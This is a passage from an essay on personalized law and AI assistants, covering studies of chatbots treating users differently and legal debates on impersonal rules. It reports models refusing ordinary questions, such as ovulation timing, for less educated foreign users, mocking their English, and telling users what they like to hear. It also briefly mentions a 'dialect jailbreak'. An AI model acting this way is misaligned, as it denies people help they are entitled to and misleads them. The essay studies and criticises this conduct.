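| Less educated, from the US | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Less educated, from Iran | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian, although it had shown that it could answer the questions correctly. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed with these biographies, but with another set it scored about two points lower for less educated users from the US, Iran and China. Llama did badly with every biography, including the educated American's, so its results may reflect trouble with the added text more than prejudice against particular users.

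Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions without a biography and 3.0% of those from less educated Americans. It declined to tell a villager which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs on, and suggested a subject closer to his interests. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals by hand and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in Claude's responses to less educated users 44% of the time. Some answers imitated broken English. GPT-4 and Llama refused questions from these users no more often than questions without a biography.

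The biographies were caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves that way before asking a science question. But an assistant with memory can store similar facts about a real user and use them in later conversations.

The other two studies looked at refusals and at names. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, each after an introduction that stated or implied something about the user. They kept only requests that the model refused for some sample users and not others, so their refusal rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The model refused 76% of requests for conservative political positions when the user seemed liberal, and 44% when the user seemed conservative. For liberal positions, the rates were 68% when the user seemed conservative and 40% when the user seemed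 liberal.

GPT-3.5 also refused younger, female and Asian-American users more often when they asked for prohibited information, such as how people cheat on tests. These results are less certain than the political ones, because two sets of introductions written for the same ethnic group also produced significantly different refusal rates on these requests. Details of the introductions may therefore explain part of the gaps.

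Even a user's favorite football team affected how often GPT-3.5 refused requests. The model tended to treat fans of teams with conservative supporters like conservatives (a correlation of 0.42), and it refused Los Angeles Chargers fans unusually often on every kind of request. This is the proxy problem, and it arose even though nobody had selected football or politics as an input.

OpenAI's own study gave more reassuring results. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested six OpenAI models on real requests, changing only the user's first name to suggest a different sex or race. The roughly 1.1 million distinct requests covered 66 common tasks, such as writing a résumé. When GPT-4o graded GPT-4o mini's answers, the grades showed no statistically significant differences in quality by sex or race.

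Eloundou and colleagues also looked for harmful stereotypes. If someone asks for "ECE" projects, for example, a model might suggest early childhood education to a woman and electrical engineering to a man. Because answers vary at random, they subtracted the cases that reversed a stereotype from those that fit it. The net rate for sex was below 0.1% for every model on a random sample of chats. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks. It exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories, while the other models stayed below 1%. Human raters agreed closely with the AI grader about sex (a correlation of 0.86) but much less about stereotypes of Hispanic users (0.34), so the racial results are less reliable.

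The name study doesn't refute the biography study, because a first name is a weak clue to someone's education. Eloundou and colleagues also kept the wording of each request the same, so they couldn't detect whether a model gave worse answers to people who write differently.

### What newer tests have found

Outright refusals seem to have become less of a problem. *HealMed* (2026) asked models open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them, most often in Zulu (2%) and Swahili (1.5%). The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, or about two questions out of 3,600, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models and found no sign that any of them refused more often because of a text's dialect, but it did find that models reproduced racial stereotypes when they answered.

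Some smaller and older models are exceptions. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which gave models personas rather than testing real users, Llama models wrongly refused 48% of tasks with a Black persona and 41% with a white one. For Google's Gemma 2 models, the figures were 9% and 6%. The choice of model therefore mattered far more than the persona's race.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested whether models respond to what users say about themselves or to how they write. They had two small open models complete sentences from Wikipedia on sensitive subjects. In some versions the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man, and in others only the dialect of the instruction changed. Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white, while the Qwen model never refused. Nearly 98% of Gemma's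 refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and may often have resulted from confusion about an unfinished sentence.

Haq and Saldías's other main result, which they call a "dialect jailbreak", is that users who wrote in dialect got far fewer refusals than users who stated an identity. The stated identity seems to account for most of this difference. Gemma evaded 630 requests from users who said they were Black, compared with 116 in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and 95 in standard English with no stated identity. AAVE by itself did little to reduce refusals, but Singlish, the Singaporean dialect, reduced them to 16.

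Tests of speech models gave similar results. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that these models made little use of age and gender cues in a speaker's voice, but tailored their answers sharply when told the speaker's gender. If models react most strongly to explicit labels, a stored memory such as "user is a Black man" could do more harm than cues in the man's writing.

A model that answers everyone can still answer them differently. For *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 for career advice on behalf of users who differed in age, gender and nationality. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 hedged significantly more with younger men. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) put 50 mental-health questions to a model, varying the user's stated sexual orientation or gender identity.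 The model answered every question, but it brought up the user's identity in 39 of 50 answers to LGBTQIA+ users and 2 of 50 answers to straight users. Mentioning identity might comfort someone who is worried about coming out but annoy someone who wants help with insomnia.

The quality of answers also still depends on how people write. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real writing requests from Chinese into English at different levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raising one aspect of fluency by one level on a four-level scale improved the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5, while a tenfold increase in model size improved it by about 0.21 points. Moving from the lowest level to the highest on the aspect with the largest effect could therefore improve the answer about twice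 as much as using a model ten times larger.

The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes, but they did copy weak organization and limited vocabulary. This is a particular problem for someone who wants help with a job application because their English isn't fluent. Part of the gap may be unavoidable, since fluency in the study includes how fully a request develops its ideas. A model can do less with a vague request, though a good assistant could still ask what the user meant.

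*Lost in Simulation* (2026) provides rarer evidence from real people. Among participants aged 18 to 34, AI agents completed 49.2% of tasks for speakers of standard American English and 41.0% for speakers of AAVE. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as experience with AI, so dialect may not explain the whole gap. Whatever the cause, the lower success rate matters to people who need the task done.

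These tests suggest that newer models rarely refuse to help people because of who they are, but still give some people worse or differently framed answers. The tests all appeared before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and none repeats the 2024 biography experiment on a recent version of Claude, so it is unclear whether the condescension remains. OpenAI's reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 still include a first-person fairness evaluation, which measures part of the problem.

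### A test for unequal treatment

Three questions can help separate acceptable tailoring from discrimination, intended or not. Is the trait relevant to the purpose of the rule? Does the benefit justify the burden on the person, given the alternatives? Can the person find out about the treatment and contest it? A personalized voting age might rely on a relevant trait, but its benefit would not justify the burden.

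Protections for teenagers are mostly compatible with treating people as equals. Age is relevant to whether a chatbot should engage in sexual roleplay, and the burden is temporary. Because everyone starts out under 18, a rule based on age can treat people equally over a lifetime, which a rule based on race can't. The justification is weaker for a restriction that doesn't protect anyone, such as a study mode that a teenager can switch off by deleting a word. Adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for minors can appeal, but a mature seventeen-year-old can't.

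Using simpler language for a struggling reader is consistent with treating people as equals if the model keeps the substance and bases its choice on that person's own messages. Someone who has twice asked what "hepatic" means will probably prefer "liver". It is not consistent if the model assumes that a user from Iran needs simple words, or drops a warning to shorten the answer. The purpose also matters, since a reader may want a plain explanation of a lease but a sophisticated letter to the landlord. The user can easily correct the model, but only if they notice the change, so the model should say that it has simplified the answer and offer a fuller version. The model can't be relied on to identify which of its assumptions are sound. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) found that models given a few facts about a user invent others, and that their checks on their own claims can mislead.

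Refusing a non-specialist is justified only when expertise or authorization changes how dangerous the request is. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This capability could justify asking for proof of a legitimate role, even though some honest students will lose out. It doesn't justify withholding the usual dose of acetaminophen from someone who isn't a nurse, or a fact about ovulation from a man who left school early. A lack of education is not evidence of bad intentions, and people without a doctor or library nearby may need the answer most. Anyone refused help with a dangerous request should be told why and given a way to show that the decision was wrong.

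Giving dialect speakers weaker answers fails every part of the test. Dialect is relevant to understanding a request but not to how good the answer should be, and the worse answer serves no purpose that could justify it. Speakers also have almost no chance to contest it, because they never see the answer someone else would have received. The developer therefore has to look for the difference by sending the model the same requests in several dialects and comparing the results. Real speakers should write some of those requests, since a synthetic one such as "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this" may reveal little about how the model responds to people who speak the dialect.

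## Whether people still share a public standard

When a road has one posted speed limit, every driver can read it, follow it and notice when another driver breaks it, but chatbot users rarely see how the model treats anyone else. Some critics of personalized law think a community loses something when it gives up common rules, even if each person's own rule is accurate and fair.

### Why Endicott thinks law is impersonal

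Porat told the University of Chicago Law School that lawmakers hadn't tried personalization earlier mostly because it wasn't feasible before the data revolution. Endicott thinks the reason is that law, by its nature, regulates a community through rules that apply to classes of people. If a machine gave each person separate commands, the community would have no general rules, except perhaps one requiring everybody to obey the machine.

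Ben-Shahar and Porat's book opens with a story in which a man called David gets a $97 parking fine, while an acquaintance with a lower income was fined $39 in the same neighborhood. A city could set these amounts by multiplying a basic fine by 2.5 for drivers in a higher income band. Endicott supports such a scheme if officials can run it well, but calls it a better general rule and not a separate law for David. Endicott opposes "radical personalization", which means giving each person their own law in place of general rules.

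A poll tax charges everyone the same sum. The UK's income tax is also a general rule, but what each person owes depends on what they earn, whether they are married, and what they give to charity or pay into a pension. It costs far more to collect than a poll tax and is easier to cheat, but Endicott considers it so much fairer and more effective that it is well worth the cost.

A government could instead let tax collectors decide what each person can afford. Even if the collectors were honest, taxpayers would have to pay whatever the collectors said. A computer that analyzed everyone's spending could remove the risk of corruption, and it might measure ability to pay better than an income tax does. Endicott would still call the resulting tax bills arbitrary, because the only reason the state could give taxpayers would be that the computer had produced the figure.

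Suppose an income tax takes 20% of everything above $10,000, so a woman who earns $30,000 owes $4,000. If she gets a bill for $5,000, she can work out that the tax office has probably recorded her income as $35,000, and she can prove the mistake with her payslips. Now suppose the tax office instead bills her $5,000 because her spending resembles that of people who can afford that much. She can't tell which purchases raised the bill or what evidence would lower it.

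The machine might still apply the same function to every taxpayer, and so be formally as general as the tax code. Endicott's objection is therefore more convincing as a complaint about intelligibility than about generality. On this reading, a personal speed limit that drivers could calculate from a short published formula would be acceptable in the same way as income tax, but one set by a model that nobody could understand would not be, even if both systems gave most drivers the same limit.

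### Medicine and the voting age

Ben-Shahar asks why law shouldn't benefit from personalization if medicine, education and parenting do. Endicott replies that the purpose of medicine is to treat the patient, so uniform treatment has no value in itself. A doctor may prescribe a standard dose because working out the ideal one would take too long, but would prescribe the ideal dose if it could be found immediately. But law has to order the life of a community, and uniformity is often the goal.

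This reply works well for rules that govern how people deal with each other, but less well for rules that mainly serve the individual, such as the duty to warn patients about a drug's side effects. It is hard to object to a warning that fits the patient. Even so, Endicott and Yeung (2021) acknowledge in *The Death of Law?* that uniform health care can have social value as a form of solidarity.

The main example of valuable uniformity is the voting age, which Endicott would keep even if an algorithm could measure maturity more accurately. Endicott and Yeung argue that by using one age for everyone, the community signals that it refuses to rank its members by their judgment when it hands out political power. A more accurate test of maturity would destroy that signal because it would rank them in this way.

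They have no similar objection to personalized driving tests. An examiner already judges each learner's ability, and a machine that compared the learner's driving with the whole population's might judge it better. A person who fails is told that they can't yet drive safely, not that their opinion doesn't count.

Ben-Shahar and Porat don't want to personalize voting rights, and Endicott thinks this concession conclusively refutes radical personalization as a general strategy. The concession does show that they were wrong to claim personalization can serve every goal of every law. But it doesn't refute their proposals for speed limits, fines and drug warnings, because a person's standing as a citizen doesn't depend on having the same parking fine as a neighbor.

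### Who is responsible for the decision

Endicott and Yeung add an argument about responsibility. They hold that the state must let people decide certain matters for themselves (the principle of private agency) and must act through officials and institutions that can give reasons for what they do (the principle of public agency). They oppose personalization by machine wherever it would violate either principle.

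Endicott and Yeung apply the idea of private agency to Porat and Strahilevitz's plan for courts to infer from data the wishes of people who die without a will. They think this mistakes the purpose of inheritance law, because a will is an act by which someone disposes of their property, and the law gives effect to that act rather than treating it as evidence of what the person preferred. If a machine correctly predicted that a woman would like to give her uncle some money, and sent it, the uncle would have nothing to thank her for. In the extreme case, a machine could register two people as married because it predicted that they would be happy together.

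These examples go further than Porat and Strahilevitz's proposal, which would use predictions only for people who hadn't made a will. Anyone who disliked the prediction could still write one, so people would keep the power to decide, though fewer might use it. Endicott and Yeung's more damaging point is that intestacy law may have aims unrelated to the dead person's wishes, such as providing for children or letting a family stay in its home. Even a perfect prediction of those wishes wouldn't serve such aims. They don't object to software that drafts a will for someone to sign, change or ignore.

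To explain public agency, Endicott and Yeung describe a senior tribunal with too many cases. It could hand the simple ones to a junior tribunal of newly qualified lawyers, or to a program that predicts what the senior tribunal would decide. Even if the program were always right and the junior lawyers sometimes weren't, they would choose the lawyers, because the lawyers would listen to arguments and decide on the basis of the law, while the program would only simulate a judgment. The program's designers might be able to explain how it turned the inputs into an output, but that wouldn't give a losing party the justification they want for the result.

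A defender of the program could reply that the legislature had good reasons for adopting it, and that these cover each result. Endicott and Yeung accept this reasoning for traffic lights, since nobody needs a reasoned decision about which lane gets a green light. They also accept it, at least in principle, for drunk driving. A ban on driving while "unduly dangerous" would match the law's purpose but leave too much to the police. A blood-alcohol limit is easy to enforce but treats people alike even though alcohol affects them differently. Software that judged each person's driving directly could avoid both faults. The disagreement is therefore about which decisions need reasons of their own. A criminal conviction plainly needs them, but it is less clear whether a decision that a ride-hailing driver is or isn't an employee does, because thousands of nearly identical cases may depend on the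 same few facts.

The distinction between acting and having one's preferences predicted is useful for AI assistants. A user who writes "argue the other side of whatever I say" has chosen one-sided answers and can take responsibility for that choice, while a user whose assistant has learned that they enjoy agreement and started agreeing with them hasn't chosen anything. OpenAI's rule that only an explicit request can change a default such as objectivity is consistent with this distinction. OpenAI defends the rule by saying that an explicit instruction keeps the change transparent.

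### Coordination

Some rules, such as which side of the road to drive on, work only if they are the same for everyone. Endicott notes that Ben-Shahar and Porat agree it would be "a disaster" to let some people drive on the left. Their book has a chapter on coordination, and the University of Chicago Law School lists the loss of coordination among the impediments they discuss, since uniform rules help traffic, trade and litigation run smoothly.

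Coordination doesn't always require uniformity, however. Endicott and Yeung point out that traffic jams often form because drivers all take the same route. A system that sent them different ways would coordinate them better. This works when a single system can track everyone and direct them all at once, but much less well when people have to coordinate by watching each other.

Personal speed limits fall into the harder category. Hellgardt (2026), in *Ethical Perspectives on Personalized Law*, argues that they would make highways less safe, because the law can't guide people if nobody can tell whether another driver is breaking it. The effect on safety is uncertain, since drivers already adjust to trucks, learners and slow cars, and the limits would aim to slow the fastest of the dangerous drivers. The loss of guidance is more certain. A driver with a limit of 40 who sees a car doing 50 can't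 tell whether the other driver is allowed to do 50, and neither can a pedestrian.

Personalized rules also raise a problem for contracts. Hellgardt argues that both parties must be subject to the same default rules, since otherwise the defaults no longer save anyone the trouble of negotiating. For example, a wheelchair user who buys a television might have home as the default place of delivery, while the seller's default is the shop. The law then has to base the rule for both on one party's traits, which the other party has to find out. An online store could do this automatically at checkout, but a private seller who advertises an old television might not know the buyer's default until the buyer asks about delivery.

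Hellgardt concludes from such cases that personalized rules that balance people's interests must be reciprocal, taking account of everyone involved and not only the person the law is meant to help. This can require many more rules. A system that distinguishes only between 100 kinds of buyer needs 100 rules, but one that also distinguishes between 100 kinds of seller needs up to 10,000.

AI assistants create fewer problems of this sort because most conversations involve one person. The problems appear when people use assistants for something they do together. A teacher who expects the class's AI tutor to give only hints can't plan homework properly if it gives some students full solutions. Two colleagues who ask whether they may send a client's file abroad need the same answer, even if one wants more detail than the other.

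### Following the same rules as everyone else

Common rules may also matter to people apart from their practical use. Mayson raises the possibility that people would lose the communal experience of complying with shared rules. People who wait at the same red lights and file taxes by the same deadline, for example, know roughly what the law requires of their neighbors and can sympathize or complain accordingly.

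The loss of a shared standard is hard to weigh. Few people value a 35-mile-an-hour speed limit as a bond with their fellow citizens, and many would give it up for safer roads. The loss seems more serious where different treatment is visible and humiliating. Hellgardt describes someone who at 25 still isn't allowed to buy alcohol, or needs a parent's consent for every contract, and who might become isolated as a result. Others might stop going out with friends for fear that the rule would expose them. A uniform age limit doesn't embarrass people in this way, because everyone knows it isn't a judgment of the individual.

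People mostly talk to AI assistants alone, so they have little shared experience of rules to lose, but they can lose shared facts. Two neighbors who ask about a proposed tax can still discuss it if one gets a brisk answer and the other a gentle one. But if each assistant has learned what its user likes to hear, and so tells them different things about what the tax would do, the neighbors will find it much harder even to identify where they disagree.

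### Noticing injustice and acting on it

Stremitzer's *The Political Economy of Personalized Law* (2024) examines how common rules restrain those in power. It argues that uniform rules can protect minorities and make injustice easier to detect, while personalization weakens both social enforcement of rights and legal activism. It also warns that bad personalized law would be hard to remove and could degenerate into a social credit system, in which the state rewards and punishes people according to a general score of their conduct.

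A uniform rule can protect a minority because the majority has to live under it too. If a government wanted to keep one group out of the parks in the evening, closing them at six would annoy everybody. If it could set a closing time for each person, it could close the parks early only for that group, and most voters would never notice.

People need a comparison to tell whether they have been treated wrongly. When the same rule applies to everyone, someone treated worse than it provides knows at once that something is wrong. But a driver with a personal speed limit may find nobody similar enough to compare with.

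Social enforcement means that ordinary people hold each other, and officials, to the rules. Shoppers who know that everyone has fourteen days to return a purchase can tell a friend that the shop is wrong to refuse. If each shopper has a different deadline, the shop may be right because the friend's deadline has passed. Personalized rules also weaken activism. A lawyer who wins a case about a uniform rule changes it for everyone, but if the case is about one person's rule, officials could adjust that person's inputs and leave everyone else's rules unchanged.

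According to Hellgardt, personalized law causes a similar loss in markets, because uniform consumer law gives all buyers a common bargaining position that vulnerable buyers couldn't maintain alone.

Uniform rules protect minorities only up to a point. A general ban on covering one's head in court applies to everyone but burdens only people whose religion requires it, so the majority can vote for it without being affected. The law against sleeping under bridges, which Ben-Shahar cites, similarly burdens the poor. Personalized rules can also make injustice easier to detect. A police officer who stops drivers on a hunch leaves little record of why, whereas a program that sets limits can log every input and output, and an auditor could search the log for groups who fare badly. Whether personalization makes injustice harder to find therefore depends on who may see the log, since an auditor with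 full access can see much more than before but an individual driver can see much less.

Ben-Shahar acknowledges the danger that governments could use personalized commands to pursue perverse policies by stealth, and lists it among the questions the book examines. The limits he accepts, especially the one on public and constitutional law, would keep personalization away from the rights that people use to criticize the government. That safeguard is real, but Stremitzer's argument also covers ordinary rules such as the park's closing time, which becomes a constitutional question only when somebody notices whom it excludes.

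### Telling a fault from an intended behavior

OpenAI's Model Spec gives users of its models something like a common rule to point to. OpenAI wants people to use it to tell whether a model's odd behavior is a mistake or intended. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it would violate the Spec by first asking the user to justify the business ethically. A user who is asked for that justification can therefore report a fault without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. If OpenAI wanted its models to ask for such justifications, the company would have to change the text, and people could see the change and object.

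OpenAI also connects the Spec to fairness, on the ground that people need to understand how and why an AI system is treating them as it is. But the Spec describes the model and not the whole product. OpenAI notes that what users interact with also includes custom instructions, memory, monitoring and the enforcement of its policies. Once these vary from person to person, the text alone no longer settles whether a behavior is a fault. Suppose that a user asks for the tobacco plan and does get a lecture:

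| Possible cause | Is it a fault? | Where the user could look |
|---|---|---|
| The model has departed from the Spec | Yes | The published example |
| An anti-smoking charity runs the app and told the model to discourage such plans | No, the operator wanted it | Nowhere, if the operator keeps its instructions private |
| The user once wrote "always challenge my plans" in the custom instructions | No, the user asked for it | The user's own settings |
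| The product has stored the fact that the user's father died of lung cancer | Debatable | The stored memories, if the product shows them |
| Age prediction has put an adult in the teen version | Yes, though the mistake is about age | The age setting |

Hidden operator instructions do the most damage, because the user can't check them and may not suspect they exist. Operators have some good reasons for secrecy. A company may have spent months on its instructions, and a shop that published its conditions for a refund would invite people to recite them. But an operator could disclose the kind of restriction without the wording, for example by saying that the app discourages smoking. A user who got a lecture about smoking would then know it was intended and could ask another assistant.

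Memory is harder to disclose usefully, because a user can read a stored fact and still not know whether it affected a particular answer. The product could let the user ask the same question again without memory, which would show the difference more clearly than a list of stored facts does.

A user's own settings cause that user little confusion, but they confuse everyone else. Someone who posts a screenshot of a biased answer may have asked for bias in a setting or an earlier message that the screenshot doesn't show. Other people can't tell whether the answer reveals a fault, and the company can blame a real fault on the user's settings. Tailoring therefore weakens social enforcement in AI, because one user's complaint no longer proves much about what other users get.

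### Testing a model that treats people differently

Outside testers face the same difficulty. A tester who opens a new account sees how the model responds to a person with no history, custom instructions or employer, which may be quite different from what someone who has used it for two years sees. Common Sense Media ran into this with parental alerts. The alerts arrived only on accounts that had existed for some time, so tests on a new and an older account would have supported opposite conclusions.

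OpenAI has released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests designed to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, with a few representative examples for each. This is a sensible way to check the model's basic behavior, but covering every kind of user as well would take far more tests. If a product varied its answers based on only ten yes-or-no facts about a person, it would have 1,024 kinds of user. Running 500 prompts five times for each kind, to allow for random variation, would take 2.56 million conversations.

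Testers can reduce this number by changing one fact at a time. They set up two accounts that differ only in, say, the stated age, send both the same prompts, and compare the answers. The studies of names and biographies used this method, which gives good evidence that the changed fact caused any difference in the answers. It can miss rules that depend on a combination of facts, such as one that applies only to young users who also write about medicine. Testers also have to guess which facts matter, and few people would think to test some of them, such as the user's football team.

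Users could donate their conversations so that testers can see how the product treats people with long histories. Testers could also put the same questions to a blank account and compare the answers. But the volunteers probably wouldn't be typical users, and their conversations may contain information about friends and relatives who never agreed to share it.

Both methods are poor at finding treatment that few users receive. Suppose a company with as many users as ChatGPT applies a hidden rule to one user in a thousand, or a million people. A tester who examined 100 random accounts would have less than a 10% chance of including at least one affected user, and would need about 3,000 accounts for a 95% chance.

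An auditor with access to the company's systems could avoid most of this guesswork. The company would list every condition that changes the instructions a model receives, and the auditor would test each condition and check the list against a sample of real conversations. The auditor could also rerun a public set of tests with different memories and operator instructions to see which of the Spec's promises still hold. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor, as they already do with companies' financial accounts they can't inspect.

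### Where the comparison with law fails

Some arguments about personalized law apply poorly to AI companies because users can often change provider. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is condescending can try Claude the same afternoon, while a driver who dislikes a speed limit would have to leave the country or give up driving. Being able to switch makes bad tailoring less harmful, though not for users who don't notice it or can't leave.

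A company also doesn't punish people. Most users face at worst a refusal or a closed account, and neither calls for the safeguards of a criminal trial. But losing verified access could be worse than a fine for a security tester who needs it to work. Companies that rely on their power to withdraw access should therefore explain why they withdraw it and offer a way to appeal.

The biggest difference from personalized law is that users of AI systems request much of the tailoring. A person who asks for short answers in Spanish has chosen them, and nobody else has a claim to the same treatment. This removes most objections to variation in style, language and depth. This reasoning doesn't apply to tailoring that users never asked for, such as changes based on predicted age, or to tailoring that works against them.

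Endicott and Yeung think the state should generally let private people act arbitrarily, for example by marrying or leaving their money to someone for no good reason, but that public bodies must always be able to justify what they do. AI companies don't fit neatly into either category. A small firm that makes a chatbot with an eccentric personality should be as free as a novelist. But a company whose rules decide what a billion people can find out about medicines or elections has a kind of power that people normally expect its holder to justify. Eidenmueller wants the state to restrain such powerful private actors, while Verstein would generally leave personalized rules to private bodies. These views conflict less than they seem to if the state requires companies to disclose how they tailor their rules but leaves most of the tailoring to them.

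### Publishing the function

Defenders of personalization can answer many of these objections by proposing to make the tailoring public. A state or company would publish the function that turns people's traits into rules and tell each person which version applied to them and why. It would also keep a core of rules the same for everyone.

Suppose a state published a rule setting the speed limit on a road at 50, minus 5 for anyone who has held a license for less than two years and minus 5 for each crash they caused in the past three years, with a minimum of 35. A new driver with one crash would get a limit of 40. The driver could check the arithmetic, dispute the crash, and predict that the limit would rise in time. Newspapers could argue about whether new drivers should lose 5 or 10. A lawyer who got a court to strike down a deduction would change the limit for everyone it affected. Such a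 rule restores most of what Endicott values in the income tax, along with the basis for activism that Stremitzer fears losing.

Publishing the formula doesn't fully restore a public standard. A pedestrian still can't tell whether a passing car is within its speed limit unless the car displays the number, which would reveal the driver's record to everyone on the street. People would share a formula but not the experience of obeying the same limit. Publication wouldn't make a personalized voting age acceptable either, because ranking people's judgment is just as insulting in public as in secret. People can also learn from a published formula which facts to misstate.

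A notice telling each person which version they have can provide information that a general document setting out the formula can't, such as that age prediction has moved an adult into the teen version. The notice is most useful when it names the fact that made the difference and explains how to correct it. A notice that says only "We have adjusted your experience" would satisfy a rule requiring notice without helping anyone.

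The fixed core makes testing easy. If everyone who mentions suicide should get the same crisis help, a single failure to give it is a fault, whatever the user's age, history or settings, and the company can't attribute it to tailoring.

All of this is much harder when a learned model computes the function. A company could publish the millions or billions of numbers inside the model, but a driver who read them would not learn what the limit is. The function may also change. *Unstable Personalized Law* found that retraining can shift individual scores, so a person who understood last year's model might have to start again with this year's.

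Software can generate an explanation of a learned model's output, perhaps that the driver's age and address mattered most. By Endicott and Yeung's argument, that describes how the model produced the number but doesn't justify it. It would be more practical to let drivers enter different facts and see how the limit changed. They would learn a good deal about their own case, though dishonest drivers would also learn what to fake. Designers could also use simpler models, such as decision trees, whose steps people can follow. These may be less accurate, but some loss of accuracy is probably worth accepting for a rule that restricts people's freedom.

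The Model Spec has a special form of this problem, because anyone can read it but a learned model has to apply it. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can behave correctly in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in new situations. The function that users get from the trained model may therefore differ from the one OpenAI intends and describes in the published text. Without that text, nobody could call the difference a fault, but only testing can show how large it is.

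Often a learned model needs to supply only one fact to a written rule. In age prediction, for example, the rule that teenagers get extra protection is public, and the model estimates only whether a user is under 18. Users can't follow how the model makes this estimate, just as few drivers could explain the chemistry of a breathalyzer. But a person's age is independent of the estimate, so a birth certificate can prove the model wrong, as a blood test can correct a faulty breathalyzer. No document could do the same for a machine's estimate of what a taxpayer can afford or how mature a voter is, because people don't agree closely enough on what "afford" and "mature" mean to recognize a mistake.
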